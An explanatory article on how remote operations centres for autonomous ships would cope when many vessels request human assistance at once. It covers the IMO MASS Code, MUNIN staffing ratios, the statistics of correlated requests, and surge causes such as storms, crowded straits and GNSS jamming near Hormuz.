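# Simultaneous assistance requests from autonomous ships and the surge of work at remote operations centres

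## How autonomous ships call on people ashore

An autonomous ship can carry out some or all of its functions, such as steering, avoiding collisions or running its engines, without human intervention under stated conditions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the safety rules for shipping, calls it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. In the designs now on trial, a ship that meets something its systems cannot handle sends a message to a remote operations centre, a site away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. An assistance request is any message from a ship that requires a person to look, decide or take control.

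One team ashore can look after several ships in this way, which is much of the commercial appeal. In *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (June 2026), researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF name lower costs and a shortage of seafarers among the motives. A 2021 industry survey projected a shortfall of about 89,000 officers by 2026. The saving depends on requests arriving more or less one at a time. A storm, interference with satellite navigation or a shared software fault can make several ships send requests at about the same time. Such a common-cause event can cause a surge, a period when the ships needing help outnumber the free operators.

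In May 2026 governments adopted IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which they have been free to apply since 1 July. The Code is voluntary for now, but a binding version is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). It covers cargo ships, and it applies to an autonomous or remotely operated function even when there are people aboard to do other jobs. A ship with a full bridge team can therefore be a MASS, so claims about how many MASS one centre supervises may include such ships.

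### The limits that trigger a request

Every autonomous ship should have an operational envelope, which IMO defines as a description of the ship's capabilities and limitations. The envelope sets out where the ship may sail, in what traffic and weather, with what communications coverage, and which tasks are done by people and which by machines. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), the classification society ABS and three partners are studying a very large ore carrier whose bridge may be left empty only in low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. A crowded strait would fall outside those conditions, so someone would have to return to the bridge before the ship reached it.

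Each system has its own limits, and a system can exceed them while the ship as a whole stays within the envelope. The ship is then in a degraded state, which is a deviation from normal operation that could lead to something worse. For example, suppose fog blocks the cameras' view on a small coastal container ship, but the radar still gives an adequate picture for the waters it is in. The ship can continue, but with a smaller safety margin.

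If the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined in advance. It might stop and hold position, or drop anchor. IMO asks that anchoring gear work autonomously or by remote command for this purpose. Under the Code, a ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state counts as being in an unsafe state.

A fallback state gives people ashore more time to respond, and how much depends on the ship's location and the weather. The holding time is how long a ship will reliably stay safe without human help after it sends a request. It largely determines whether a late answer is a nuisance or a danger.

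### Who answers

A remote operator is a qualified person who operates or supervises ships from the centre. *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, sets out what such a centre would have to do for three kinds of ship (a short-sea feeder, a bulk carrier and a ferry) and which staff it would need. Navigators, engineers and system administrators would work under senior navigators and senior engineers, who would manage complex situations, roughly the role other texts call supervisor. Jung and colleagues concluded that navigators and engineers need almost all of the existing seagoing qualification, and they proposed a further 15-week course followed by in-service training. At least one employer, the survey company OMS Group, already recruits at that level, employing certified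 master mariners to pilot its uncrewed survey vessels (MarineLink, *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore*, 2026).

IMO requires every ship to have a human master, the person in command, in every mode of operation, and allows only one master at a time. The master may be ashore unless there are people on board, in which case the master must be on board too. Some requests need the master's decision, and no other operator can settle them.

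People in a centre also differ in how closely they watch ships. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes a European risk-assessment method that separates active from passive supervision. An active supervisor follows a ship continuously, while a passive one is available when an alert comes and may have been thinking about a different ship just before it. Giving each operator more ships shifts supervision towards the passive kind.

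### From alert to handback

The coastal container ship, for example, might be sailing by radar in fog when a group of small fishing boats appears across its route. It sends a request for assistance because its navigation system cannot find a safe path through them with the confidence its designers required.

IMO asks that each autonomous system be able to detect whether it is still operating within its own limits, since a system that cannot do so will never send a request for help. The ship then alerts the centre. The Code's examples of alerts include a critical system that is about to exceed its limits, a ship that has detected the need for a fallback state, and a ship that has tried and failed to enter one. Timing matters because the first alert gives the operator some warning, whereas by the last the safety margin has already gone. IMO also wants no more than one alert for each situation,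 where practicable, so that a single fault does not fill the screen. An abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship should be classed as an alarm, which is an alert that requires immediate attention.

Next, an operator opens the case. Under the Code, the alert should appear for handling only at the workstation of the person in charge of that task. A workstation that serves several ships should group alerts by ship and allow the operator to pass selected ships to a colleague. In the system that SINTEF and the manufacturer Kongsberg Maritime have been developing, the screens normally show only the most critical information about each vessel, which makes it possible to watch several at once. When one runs into difficulty, the screens change to a full view of that ship, and the operator then has less attention for the others.

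The operator now has to work out what is around the ship, what condition the ship is in, and what is likely to happen next. Plenty of data is available. ETP Logistics' *SEAMLESS demonstrates solutions for autonomous maritime logistics* (2026) describes a centre whose interface combines navigation systems, ship sensors, communications and logistics data. But an officer on a bridge has usually been watching the traffic develop for some time, whereas the remote operator may be seeing these fishing boats for the first time. The takeover time is the time an operator needs, once assigned to a ship, to understand its situation and act effectively. IMO asks that operators have "ample time" for this but does not specify how long.

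Once the operator understands the situation, they may only need to tell the ship to slow down and wait for the boats to clear. If that isn't enough, the operator overrides the navigation system and steers from shore. The override should be simple, independent of the navigation system, and immediate in effect.

The last step is the handback, which is easy to forget when estimating workload. Only one end may have control at a time, both ends should show clearly which one has it, and the ship must remain under control throughout the transfer. An operator who has steered clear of the fishing boats still has to check that the automatic system has its own accurate picture of the situation before handing back control. The handling time runs from when the operator opens the request until they are free for the next one, so it includes the takeover time, the decision, any remote steering and the handback.

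### Four kinds of request

Alert systems rank messages by urgency. The number of ships an operator can look after depends just as much on how much work each message requires, which varies widely.

The request that takes the least work is a notice to acknowledge. For example, a backup pump or a second radar may have failed while the ship is still within its operating envelope. The operator reads the message, judges that nothing more is necessary yet and confirms receipt. A question takes more thought. If the navigation system detects an object it cannot classify, an operator has to look at the camera image and decide, for instance, whether it shows a drifting buoy or a small boat. Once the operator answers, the ship manoeuvres on its own.

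Approving a voyage plan takes still more work, and only the master can do it. IMO asks that no navigation system use or modify a voyage plan until the master has approved it, and approval includes checking that the plan is correct. This is normal practice for a single ship, but if a storm makes ten ships propose new routes within the same hour, there are ten plans to check, however good the software that drew them up.

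Direct remote control occupies an operator almost completely. Emergencies are the extreme case, since the Code provides for dedicated operators, including the master, to be able to take control until the emergency is over, and nobody can predict how long that will be. A request can also become more demanding while it is open. For example, a notice about a failed radar becomes a case for remote control if the second radar fails in traffic. Two centres that each receive twenty requests a day may therefore have very different workloads.

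### How far practice has got

Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, runs a centre at Horten in Norway that serves three electric cargo vessels: the container ship *Yara Birkeland*, and *Marit* and *Therese*, which carry goods for the grocery company ASKO. Its project to move work ashore began in November 2024. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, Massterly received approval to operate one ship from shore in July 2025 and two ships per operator in October 2025, then began a three-ship trial in February 2026. In June 2026, the programme for *Shepherding the Fleet*, a session on the project at Advanced Maritime Technology Expo, still listed the trial as the latest step.

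In the trial of three ships per operator, the operator ashore took over the chief engineer's job, not navigation. Kongsberg Maritime said in 2024 that the engineer would monitor and control systems such as electrical power, ballast water and deck machinery from a desk. On the first three-ship shift, a single technician, Kenneth Vestly, worked from the centre with bridge teams aboard the vessels. If all three ships had had trouble at once, each would still have had its own people on the bridge. The trial is therefore good evidence that one engineer can follow three ships' machinery on an ordinary day, but it provides very little evidence about what happens when three crewless ships need a navigator at the same time.

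SINTEF reports that by June 2026 three ships were sailing without a chief engineer aboard, and one chief engineer ashore was overseeing all three. The partners want approval to move the navigator ashore next, and then the captain. *Marit* was built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but still carried two people while awaiting final approval. In late May the SEAMLESS project, whose 26 partners include SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime, demonstrated how to manage several vessels in the fjord as one fleet.

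SINTEF also reports that developers would handle simultaneous trouble by passing responsibility to another remote crew. This is sensible, but it assumes that a second crew is on duty, knows the ships and is not busy with its own fleet in the same storm. A demonstration arranged for customers and regulators is unlikely to test those assumptions much.

Operators of small uncrewed survey and surveillance craft have gone further in taking people off the vessel. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, Carsten Haagensen (2026) of the marine survey company Ocean Infinity describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East in which several vessels can work at once under a single onshore centre, with operators stepping in when necessary. However, Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, writes that the industry is only beginning to move from one operator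 per vessel to operators who oversee several. IMO likewise describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, though successful trials are increasing.

There is no record yet of a large autonomous fleet at sea going through a surge of assistance requests, and research on remote operations centres is thin. Neurohr and colleagues found that few hazard studies of automated ships explicitly consider the centre. Estimates of how a centre would cope therefore have to rely on design studies, such as the staffing plan of the European research project MUNIN, on simulator experiments, and on other fleets that people supervise remotely, especially robotaxis. The robotaxi evidence is the most realistic because it comes from an actual surge, but it should be applied to ships with care, since a ship that stops its engines drifts with the wind and current, whereas a stopped car stays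 where it is.

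## Why the average number of ships per operator hides the peak

A planning figure of six ships per operator comes from MUNIN, a European Union project that, between September 2012 and August 2015, worked out how a dry bulk carrier might cross an ocean with nobody aboard. In *Control centre for unmanned ships*, Rødseth (2014) listed these staffing assumptions for every 30 ships: five operators, one relief operator with a workstation for six ships, one supervisor, one engineer, one captain and one situation room.

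In *Final Report*, MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015) explain that an operator who cannot resolve a problem would ask the supervisor, who can move work between operators and call in the engineer or the captain. If a ship needs precise steering from shore, the captain and the operator would steer it from the situation room. The plan has one captain and one situation room per 30 ships, so only one ship in the group can be steered this way at a time, although an operator can still make small course changes from an ordinary desk.

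The figure of six ships per operator came from a monitoring routine and had little to do with how often ships would ask for help. Porathe (2022), who led MUNIN's work on the centre, recalls in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* that each operator was to spend ten minutes "virtually onboard" each vessel checking key readings, so that every ship got a visit once an hour. Six visits fill the hour, so an operator who spends 20 minutes on one ship's problem misses visits to two others. Porathe now jokes that five ships and ten minutes for coffee would be better.

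The routine also gave each operator six ships only on the open ocean with very little traffic, and fewer as traffic increased. According to MUNIN's *Final Report Summary*, the ship would sail autonomously only on the deep-sea part of its voyage, and a crew on board would handle congested waters and the approach to port. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, adds that an operator mooring a ship would probably have only that one. Six was thus close to a maximum for good conditions. The conditions that made it plausible do not hold for coastal ships that sail from berth to berth without a crew.

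MUNIN's documents differ on the details. Porathe remembers about 100 ships in three control rooms, each with six operators and a supervisor. *Quantitative assessment*, the project's cost study (Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues, 2015), has 90 ships, 15 operators and five situation rooms, whereas Rødseth's ratio would give three situation rooms. All these versions have six ships per operator, but they differ in their capacity for handling several serious problems at once, which matters most in a surge.

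### A fleet of 30 ships

Suppose a centre looks after 30 autonomous ships with five operators on duty, as in MUNIN's plan. Each ship sends one assistance request a day, and each request occupies an operator for 20 minutes. The request rate and handling time are round numbers chosen for illustration.

Thirty 20-minute requests a day add up to ten hours of work. Spread over 24 hours, that keeps an average of 0.42 operators busy, or about 8% of the five operators. A manager could reasonably conclude from this figure that the centre has plenty of people.

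The conclusion holds if requests are independent, meaning that one ship's request does not change the odds that another ship needs help. Any one ship needs help for 20 of the 1,440 minutes in a day, or 1/72 of the time. The binomial distribution, the standard formula for the number of "yes" results in a fixed number of independent yes-or-no cases, then gives the chance of each possible number of ships needing help at once. The calculation assumes that someone picks up every request immediately. No ship needs help about 66% of the time, and exactly one does another 28% of the time. More than five ships need help at once about 3 millionths of the time, or less than two minutes a year.

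Once every 50 days, a common-cause event such as a storm or a software fault might also make 18 of the 30 ships request assistance together. The 18 and the 50 are illustrative too. The event would add only 1.2% to the 1,500 requests the ships would otherwise send over those 50 days.

| Over 50 days | Independent requests only | With one 18-ship burst |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,500 | 1,518 |
| Operator time | 500 hours | 506 hours |
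| Operators busy on average | 0.417 | 0.422 |
| Share of time with more than five ships needing help | 3 millionths | about 280 millionths |
| Ships needing help at the peak | rarely more than 3 | 18 |

The average rises from 0.417 to 0.422, a change too small to notice in a monthly report. Yet seven times a year in the example, 18 ships need a person at once and there are only five operators, so 13 ships have to wait. An analyst who had seen only ordinary days and assumed that ships need help independently of one another would put the chance of finding 18 or more ships in need of help at any given moment at about 3 in 10^26.

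Even the 280 millionths understates the problem, because it is a share of time, and most of that time is quiet. Of every 1,518 requests, 18 arrive in the burst, 13 of them when nobody is free, which is nearly 0.9% of all requests. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), a mathematical study of remote support for driverless cars, draws a similar distinction between the chance that a centre is already full and the chance that the next batch of work will overfill it. The two are the same when jobs arrive singly but differ when they arrive in batches, and the study finds that batches have a pronounced effect on service. Its batches come mainly from one car whose request goes to many people at once, so it supports the arithmetic of batches but does not show how often many vehicles request help at the same time.

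One request per ship per day may be too many. MUNIN expected unplanned help to be necessary only once per 1,000 hours. If that means once per 1,000 hours for each ship, the 30 ships would send about 36 unplanned requests in 50 days instead of 1,500, and at 20 minutes each these would keep one operator busy 1% of the time. The 18-ship burst would then increase the total number of requests by half. Automation that handles more everyday problems lowers the average but not the peak, unless it also deals with the shared cause, so the average becomes a worse guide to the peak as the ships get better at routine sailing.

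### How correlation widens the spread

The table depends on one invented event. A more general result uses the variance, which measures how widely the number of ships needing help varies around its average. For N ships, each needing help with probability p at any moment, and with the same correlation r between every pair:

**Variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]**

For a single ship that either needs help or does not, the variance is p(1 − p). If the ships are independent, the variances add up to N p(1 − p), which is 0.41 in the example. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.64 ships.

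The bracket accounts for the tendency of ships to need help together. The correlation r is 0 when the ships are independent and 1 when they always need help at the same moments. For each ship, each of the N − 1 others adds r times the variance of one ship. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) shows that the total of N equally correlated variables, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, has a variance of N + N(N − 1)r. Multiplying that by p(1 − p) gives the formula above.

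The chance that two ships both need help at once is p² + r p(1 − p), a relation that *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) uses for borrowers who may default together. If the ships are independent, r is zero and the chance is p². In the 30-ship example with the burst, r is about 0.007 if each burst involves a different random selection of 18 ships. Even this small value means that any given pair of ships needs help together about 1.5 times as often as it would if the ships were independent.

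With 30 ships the bracket is then about 1.2, so the variance rises by a fifth. If r were 0.1 the bracket would be 3.9, and if r were 1 it would be 30. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of ships, so a correlation that is negligible for two ships can greatly increase the variance across a fleet.

The variance this formula gives is a poor guide to the peak, though, because it averages over the whole period and the burst lasts only 20 minutes in every 50 days. The burst raises the variance by a fifth, and the standard deviation only from 0.64 to 0.71. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a common staffing rule, which is to cover the average load and add a safety margin proportional to the standard deviation. With a margin of three standard deviations, the burst would raise the staffing for the example from 2.3 operators to 2.5, while the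 actual peak is 18.

Fleets with the same average and the same correlation can also behave quite differently. Elmore (2020), in *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables*, reviews how statisticians treat linked yes-or-no outcomes, such as birth defects among animals from the same litter. Researchers who ignore what littermates share will overstate the precision of their estimates. In one standard model of such data, the probability can concentrate at "none" and "all", making a result near the expected value very unlikely. In the extreme case for ships, either none of the 30 asks for help or all of them do. The average could still be 0.42, but a centre staffed for about half a ship would be staffed for a load that never occurs.

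The variance formula helps show how the effect of correlation accumulates as a fleet grows, but it should not be used to set the number of operators when the main worry is a rare event that affects many ships.

### What a larger pool can and cannot do

Sharing operators across a larger fleet handles peaks very well when the ships' requests are independent. If one group of ships needs a lot of help in a given hour, another probably needs little, and its operators can assist.

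Ten fleets like the one in the example have 300 ships and, if run separately, 50 operators. If a single centre ran all ten and requests were independent, it would need only 16 operators to run short no more often than each separate centre does. The average number of ships needing help is ten times higher than for one fleet, at 4.2, but the standard deviation is only about three times higher, because independent ups and downs partly cancel out.

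Now suppose that the event that occurs every 50 days reaches all ten fleets and, as before, 60% of the ships ask for help, making 180 requests. The separate centres would have had 50 operators in total, or 3.6 requests per operator. The combined centre has 16, or about 11 requests per operator. Pooling saved 34 posts by removing spare capacity that was almost never needed on ordinary days but is needed during the surge.

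The combined centre copes much better if the event reaches only one of the ten fleets. Then 18 ships request assistance, and the centre has 16 operators to handle those requests and a handful of routine ones, whereas the fleet's own centre would have had five. Pooling therefore helps with correlated requests too, provided that the ships in the pool do not all depend on the same thing. They may well run the same software, even if they sail in different oceans and are unlikely to meet the same storm.

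If ships request help independently, the formula gives a standard deviation in workload that falls from 154% of the average for 30 ships to 49% for 300 and 15% for 3,000. If one event affects 60% of the fleet, whatever its size, the standard deviation is 167%, 85% and 72% of the average for the same three fleets, and it never falls below about 70%. Adding ships soon stops smoothing the workload because the burst of requests grows in proportion to the fleet.

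Hong and colleagues express the same contrast as a rule for how the safety margin should grow. If calls arrive independently, the margin should grow with the square root of the load, so a tenfold increase in load calls for about 3.2 times the margin. If one random factor raises or lowers the call rate for all callers, the margin has to grow in proportion to the load, so the same increase calls for ten times the margin.

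Real services can fall between the square-root and proportional cases. Hong and colleagues studied calls to 311, New York City's helpline for city services, on 96 weekdays from July to November 2017, divided into ten-minute periods. The variance grew faster than the average, roughly as the average to the power 1.21. Under their rule, a tenfold load requires about four times the margin. This is good evidence that the square-root rule understaffs a large service even on ordinary weekdays. The exponent for 311 calls cannot be applied to ships, however, because a fleet whose ships all run the same navigation software could be much closer to the proportional case.

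Similar reasoning applies to a company that divides its ships between desks, such as one for the North Sea and one for the Baltic. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) considers services with a separate group of staff for each class of customer, and finds that the best staffing can depend crucially on how the classes' arrival rates are correlated. Moving people between desks works if the desks are busy on different days. The company has to check this, because two desks that each look well staffed can run out of people in the same hour.

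### What averages are good for

The average is still the right figure for estimating payroll, because wages depend on total hours worked. Kretschmann and colleagues used six ships per operator for this purpose. Their centre for 90 ships has 15 operators on each shift, with three backup operators, three supervisors, three engineers and three captains. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes at least 5.7 employees, after allowing for holidays, training and absence. With 15 planners and administrators who work a single shift, the total is 169 people. Personnel costs come to about $116,000 per ship per year, compared with $945,000 in wages and associated costs for a crew on board.

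A burst every 50 days hardly matters for a calculation of this kind, because it adds six hours of handling time to 500, and the resulting error is far smaller than the uncertainty in the wage rates. Averages also work well for assessing routine workload, such as how many voyage plans a centre approves in a month, how much training time it can fit in, or whether operators are likely to be bored. Porathe considers keeping operators alert during long uneventful passages to be the big problem, and operators being busy 8% of the time on average is a reasonable sign of it.

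One could also reasonably argue that averages are crude only because planners calculate them over too long a period. Porathe proposes that a centre draw up a schedule for each operator and shift, mixing port entrances and narrow passages with open-ocean sailing and changing the number of ships to match. Most of this is predictable from geography and normal traffic, and the schedule would remove many peaks, including those caused by three ships reaching port on the same morning. But a schedule built from each ship's expected workload is still a set of averages. If it treats the ships separately, it will miss a fault that affects all of them in mid-ocean, when little work is expected.

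The stronger defence is economic. Daw and colleagues find that even when requests arrive in batches, remote support for driverless cars needs far fewer people than a safety driver in every car. The same is very likely true of ships, and in MUNIN's figures a centre costs far less than crews. It would be absurd to keep 30 operators on duty because 30 ships might conceivably call at once. This is an argument for having a centre, but it doesn't settle how many people the centre should have or what the ships should do while they wait.

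Averages do most harm when someone uses them to justify giving each operator more ships. Suppose five operators oversee 30 ships and are busy 8% of the time. If the number of ships doubles to 60 and the same event still makes 60% of them ask for help, the peak doubles from 18 requests to 36, with the same five people to answer. This peak doesn't show in the average workload, which rises only to 17%, or in calculations that treat requests as independent, which predict a shortage of operators for only about 100 minutes a year.

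### Figures to report beside the ratio

A centre that publishes its number of ships per operator should also report its largest credible burst, which is the greatest number of ships that one plausible event could cause to request help within a stated period. In the example, this is 18 ships within 20 minutes. The period matters because the centre could easily handle 18 requests spread over a day. The kind of help also matters because, under MUNIN's plan, the situation room could handle only one ship at a time that needed precise steering.

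"Eighteen ships, five operators" describes the example more usefully than "six ships per operator", though both are accurate, because readers can compare the burst of requests directly with the number of qualified people on the smallest shift.

The centre should also report the share of its fleet exposed to a single cause, by counting the ships that depend on the same sea area, satellite link or software version. A fleet might have 20% of its ships in any one sea area and 100% on the same software. Spreading the ships around the world would then reduce bursts that arise in one sea area, but not bursts caused by the software. The centre can also use these shares to anticipate larger bursts as the fleet grows. If 60% of a fleet depends on one thing and the company doubles the fleet without changing that share, it should expect the largest burst to double too. If the company also doubles the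 number of operators, ships per operator will stay constant, but the number of ships left waiting will double.

Exposure is an upper limit, because not every ship that runs a faulty program will be in a situation where the fault matters. Centres must judge how far below that limit the credible burst lies. Counting every ship with the same software as credible may include the whole fleet, which would make almost any centre look understaffed, while counting only what has already happened would let a new centre report zero. A centre should therefore state which event it has in mind, how often it expects such an event, and what fraction of the exposed ships it thinks would request assistance.

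The centre's own records will not quickly show how often bursts occur. If bursts arrive at random, on average once every 50 days, a 30-day trial has about a 55% chance of seeing none. If they average one every two years, a full year of records would more likely than not contain none, in which case an estimate of r from that year would be close to zero. Massterly's trial of three ships per operator has the same problem, and its ships also have bridge teams aboard. Workboat365 reports that the project is now working towards simple "traffic light" displays and monitoring of the whole fleet. Such a display could show which ships share a software version or a satellite link as easily as it shows which one has a fault. The centre could then count, before the first burst, how many ships might need help at the same time.

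## Events that make many ships ask at once

The 18-ship burst in the 30-ship example could come from a storm or a software fault. A storm might reach the ships one after another over a day, in which case five operators who take 20 minutes per request could handle them with little delay. But a software fault could stop all 18 in the same minute, leaving 13 waiting for a free operator.

The most likely causes of simultaneous requests are storms, crowded straits, interference with satellite navigation, and faults in software or communication links that many ships share. Nearly all the evidence comes from ships with crews, who can handle these problems without help from shore. It shows how quickly some of these events spread and how many ships they affect, but the number of requests an autonomous fleet would send in the same conditions can only be inferred from the ships' design and the MASS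 Code's requirements.

### Storms

IMO says designers should document the limits of each autonomous system, such as maximum wind speed and wave height. The ship should also measure its own motions, raise an alert when they pass a preset threshold, and suggest a change of course or speed. The navigation system should alert the master when conditions require departing from the voyage plan. A gale could therefore produce several requests from one ship, beginning with a new route and ending with a warning that the ship is rolling too heavily.

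Forecasts usually give days of notice, and the weather then takes hours to cross a fleet. Suppose 18 ships are spread along 600 nautical miles of a trade route and a front moves along it at 30 knots. The front takes 20 hours to get from the first ship to the last, so a ship reaches its limits about every 70 minutes. If each request takes 20 minutes, the requests fill less than a third of one operator's time. The centre would have many more requests to handle at once if the ships were close together, for example while waiting for one port to reopen, or if each request took hours because the ship needed a person throughout the gale.

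A new forecast may cause a sharper burst of requests than the wind. Weather services issue their global forecasts at fixed hours, and ships with the same route-planning software might all load a new one and propose new routes within minutes of each other. Because the master has to approve every change of plan, a storm still three days away could fill the queue. These requests are not urgent, and a centre could avoid the burst by having ships submit their plans in turn. The main danger is that an urgent request from another ship goes unopened for a while among the route changes.

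Storms also leave ships with fewer safe options. The passenger ship *Spirit of Discovery* lost propulsion in heavy weather in the Bay of Biscay on 4 November 2023, according to Marine Link's *Report into Spirit of Discovery Tragedy Released* (2026), which summarises the findings of Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. More than 100 passengers were injured and one later died. A single request in a storm could be this serious even with a full crew aboard. The case involves only one ship, so it provides little evidence about simultaneous requests. Accident reports are also a poor guide to how many ships in a given storm would have asked for help, because crews who slow down or alter course for bad weather rarely have a reason to report it.

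A storm may also weaken the link to shore. IMO asks that ships have enough connectivity to operate safely, taking weather and sea conditions into account. An ocean storm usually does not reach the centre itself, but if a centre on the coast looks after coastal ships, the gale that causes them to request help could also cut the centre's power.

### Crowded straits

Requests for assistance in straits are predictable because traffic conditions are part of a ship's operational envelope. The ship's owner should know before departure whether it may pass through a given strait on its own, and can book an operator for the passage if it may not. Requests that arise from individual encounters with other vessels are harder to schedule.

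A ship in a busy traffic lane may meet a ferry crossing from its right. The international collision regulations require the ship to keep clear, normally by turning right and passing behind the ferry. But there may be a shallow bank on that side, and another ship close astern that makes it risky to slow down. IMO asks that an action to avoid one collision should not create another situation with intolerable risk. Software designed to be cautious may find no manoeuvre that meets this standard, and would then refer the encounter to a person. An operator might resolve it with a short radio call to the ferry, but has only minutes to do so.

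Encounters of this kind are also linked, because when one ship slows down, the ships behind it have to adjust. If several of them belong to the same fleet, the centre may receive a series of requests because of a single ferry crossing. The number of requests depends on how much clearance the designers require, so a centre would need simulator runs or its own records to estimate it.

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and the Arabian peninsula, shows how much traffic in one place can change. Defense Mirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz*, citing the tracking firm Windward, reports 120 crossings on 26 February 2026, or one every 12 minutes. War with Iran began two days later, and on 4 March there were five crossings. Traffic was still low in September. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues security advice to merchant ships, used US naval data to estimate about 30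 transits a day in its advisory of 24 September (JMIC, 2026), while independent trackers counted fewer than ten.

Part of that gap probably comes from ships that trackers miss. JMIC warned in an earlier advisory that counts based on ships' own broadcasts leave out vessels that have switched off their transmitters or whose signals suffer interference. Such a count showed three tankers passing through Hormuz from 8 to 14 March 2026, compared with 107 through Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea.

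Even at 120 crossings a day, a strait alone is unlikely to produce a fleet-wide surge. If a passage takes six hours, about 30 ships are in the strait at any moment, and they belong to many companies. An operator with 30 ships around the world would seldom have more than two or three there. The exceptions are companies that run a shuttle service through narrow waters and any centre that specialises in one strait, as pilots do today. Such a centre could have every ship it supervises in the same traffic.

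Ships in a strait have less time to respond when something goes wrong. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MESHKA* (2026) describes how the bulk carrier *Meshka* ran aground on 31 May 2025 in the Öresund, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, in good visibility and light winds. At 09:40 the ship was heading south but passed a virtual buoy on the side meant for northbound traffic, which the local pilot manager called extremely uncommon. At 09:53 it passed the mark at the edge of a shoal. The shore service that monitors traffic in the strait called at 09:56 to warn the ship, and the hull touched the bottom during the call.

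The investigators blamed poor voyage planning, which had left the ship without detailed electronic charts, and named the late call from shore as a contributing factor. The shore service called 16 minutes after the first odd sign and three minutes after the ship reached the shoal. It did not control the ship, so the comparison with a remote operations centre is imperfect. Still, people ashore missed a single ship heading for a charted shoal on a clear morning. An operator already handling two requests could easily be later in responding to a third from a ship in a strait.

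### Interference with satellite navigation

Ships find their position mainly from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts that position to nearby vessels and shore stations, so a bad position on one ship can mislead others. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime*, which summarises a report by Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver gives no position, while spoofing supplies false signals that make the receiver give a wrong position that looks legitimate.

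Jamming causes an obvious loss of position. An autonomous ship that can navigate well enough by radar and cameras might carry on in a degraded state, but one that cannot would request assistance. If a jammer covers an area with ten ships of the second kind, a centre should expect ten requests within minutes.

A ship whose satellite positioning signal is spoofed may not request assistance, because its navigation system still has a position, and the map ashore shows the same false one. The ship sends a request only when other data contradict that position, such as a depth reading that doesn't match the chart, and by then it may be close to danger. The request also takes longer to handle, because the operator can't trust the display and has to work out the ship's real position from radar or camera images.

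Crude spoofing is easier to catch. Insurance Journal's *Ship Clusters and Speeding Tankers Point to Hormuz Jamming* (2026) describes the tanker *Asprouda*, whose signal off Jebel Ali showed it moving at 102.2 knots, when similar tankers reach about 16. Any sensible program would reject that reading, and the ship would then behave much like a jammed one. Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which vessels near the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards Hormuz, and false tracks are much harder to reject when their speed is believable.

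One episode of GNSS interference can also set off several alerts on the same ship. *The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety*, the Royal Institute's report, found that satellite receivers were unnecessarily connected to equipment, including radar and radios, that could do its main job without them. IMO asks designers to plan for foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once. An autonomous ship with these connections could lose its position and some of the equipment the operator would use to check it.

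#### The Strait of Hormuz

The largest episode so far began on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Lloyd's List's *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise* reported 283 affected vessels that day and 559 on 7 March. Over the eight days, it reported 3,719 incidents involving 2,694 vessels, typically lasting seven to eight hours each. If the average duration was close to that, roughly 135 to 155 ships had unreliable position data at any moment.

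The speed of the onset matters more for staffing than the total. In an earlier article, Lloyd's List reported 276 affected ships on the first day and 420 on the third, when there were 672 separate incidents. That is an average of about 1.6 incidents per affected ship, so an operator who had dealt with a ship in the morning might have heard from it again in the afternoon. These daily figures would be the same whether 200 ships lost their positions in one minute or evenly through the day, which are very different problems for a centre.

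Counts also vary with the method. Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* reports more than 1,650 vessels affected on 7 March, about three times the Lloyd's List figure for that day. Lloyd's List's early tally covered cargo-carrying ships, while Windward looked for interference with either GPS or AIS and may have included more kinds of vessel. Both sources use "jamming" for events that put ships in false positions, so neither total shows how many ships would have asked for help and how many would have sailed on with a wrong position.

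In September, JMIC described the interference as recurring. In November, Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that it was reaching up to 1,000 ships a day and that companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. Although each episode lasts hours, the threat has persisted for more than eight months.

An episode in 2025 is more useful for estimating the share of a fleet that might be affected. According to Freight News' *Strait of Hormuz GPS jamming raises alarm*, Windward found that jamming affected about 1,600 vessels, including small craft, over one weekend. At the peak, nearly a quarter of all vessels in the region had some disruption within 24 hours. If a company had eight of its 30 ships in the region, about two would be affected in a day, which five operators could handle even if both ships called at once. However,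 ships close together are likely to lose their signals together, so if all eight were waiting at the same anchorage, one jammer could reach them all.

#### The Red Sea and the Baltic

Interference in the Red Sea affected fewer ships but lasted about as long. Windward counted more than 180 affected vessels there in the first quarter of 2025, according to India Seatrade News. False positions jumped by an average of 6,300 kilometres, which software should detect easily. MSCIO (2025), the security centre of the European Union's naval operation Atalanta, reported interference on 22 May that could last for short periods or for hours, and its 10 June report again described effects lasting hours.

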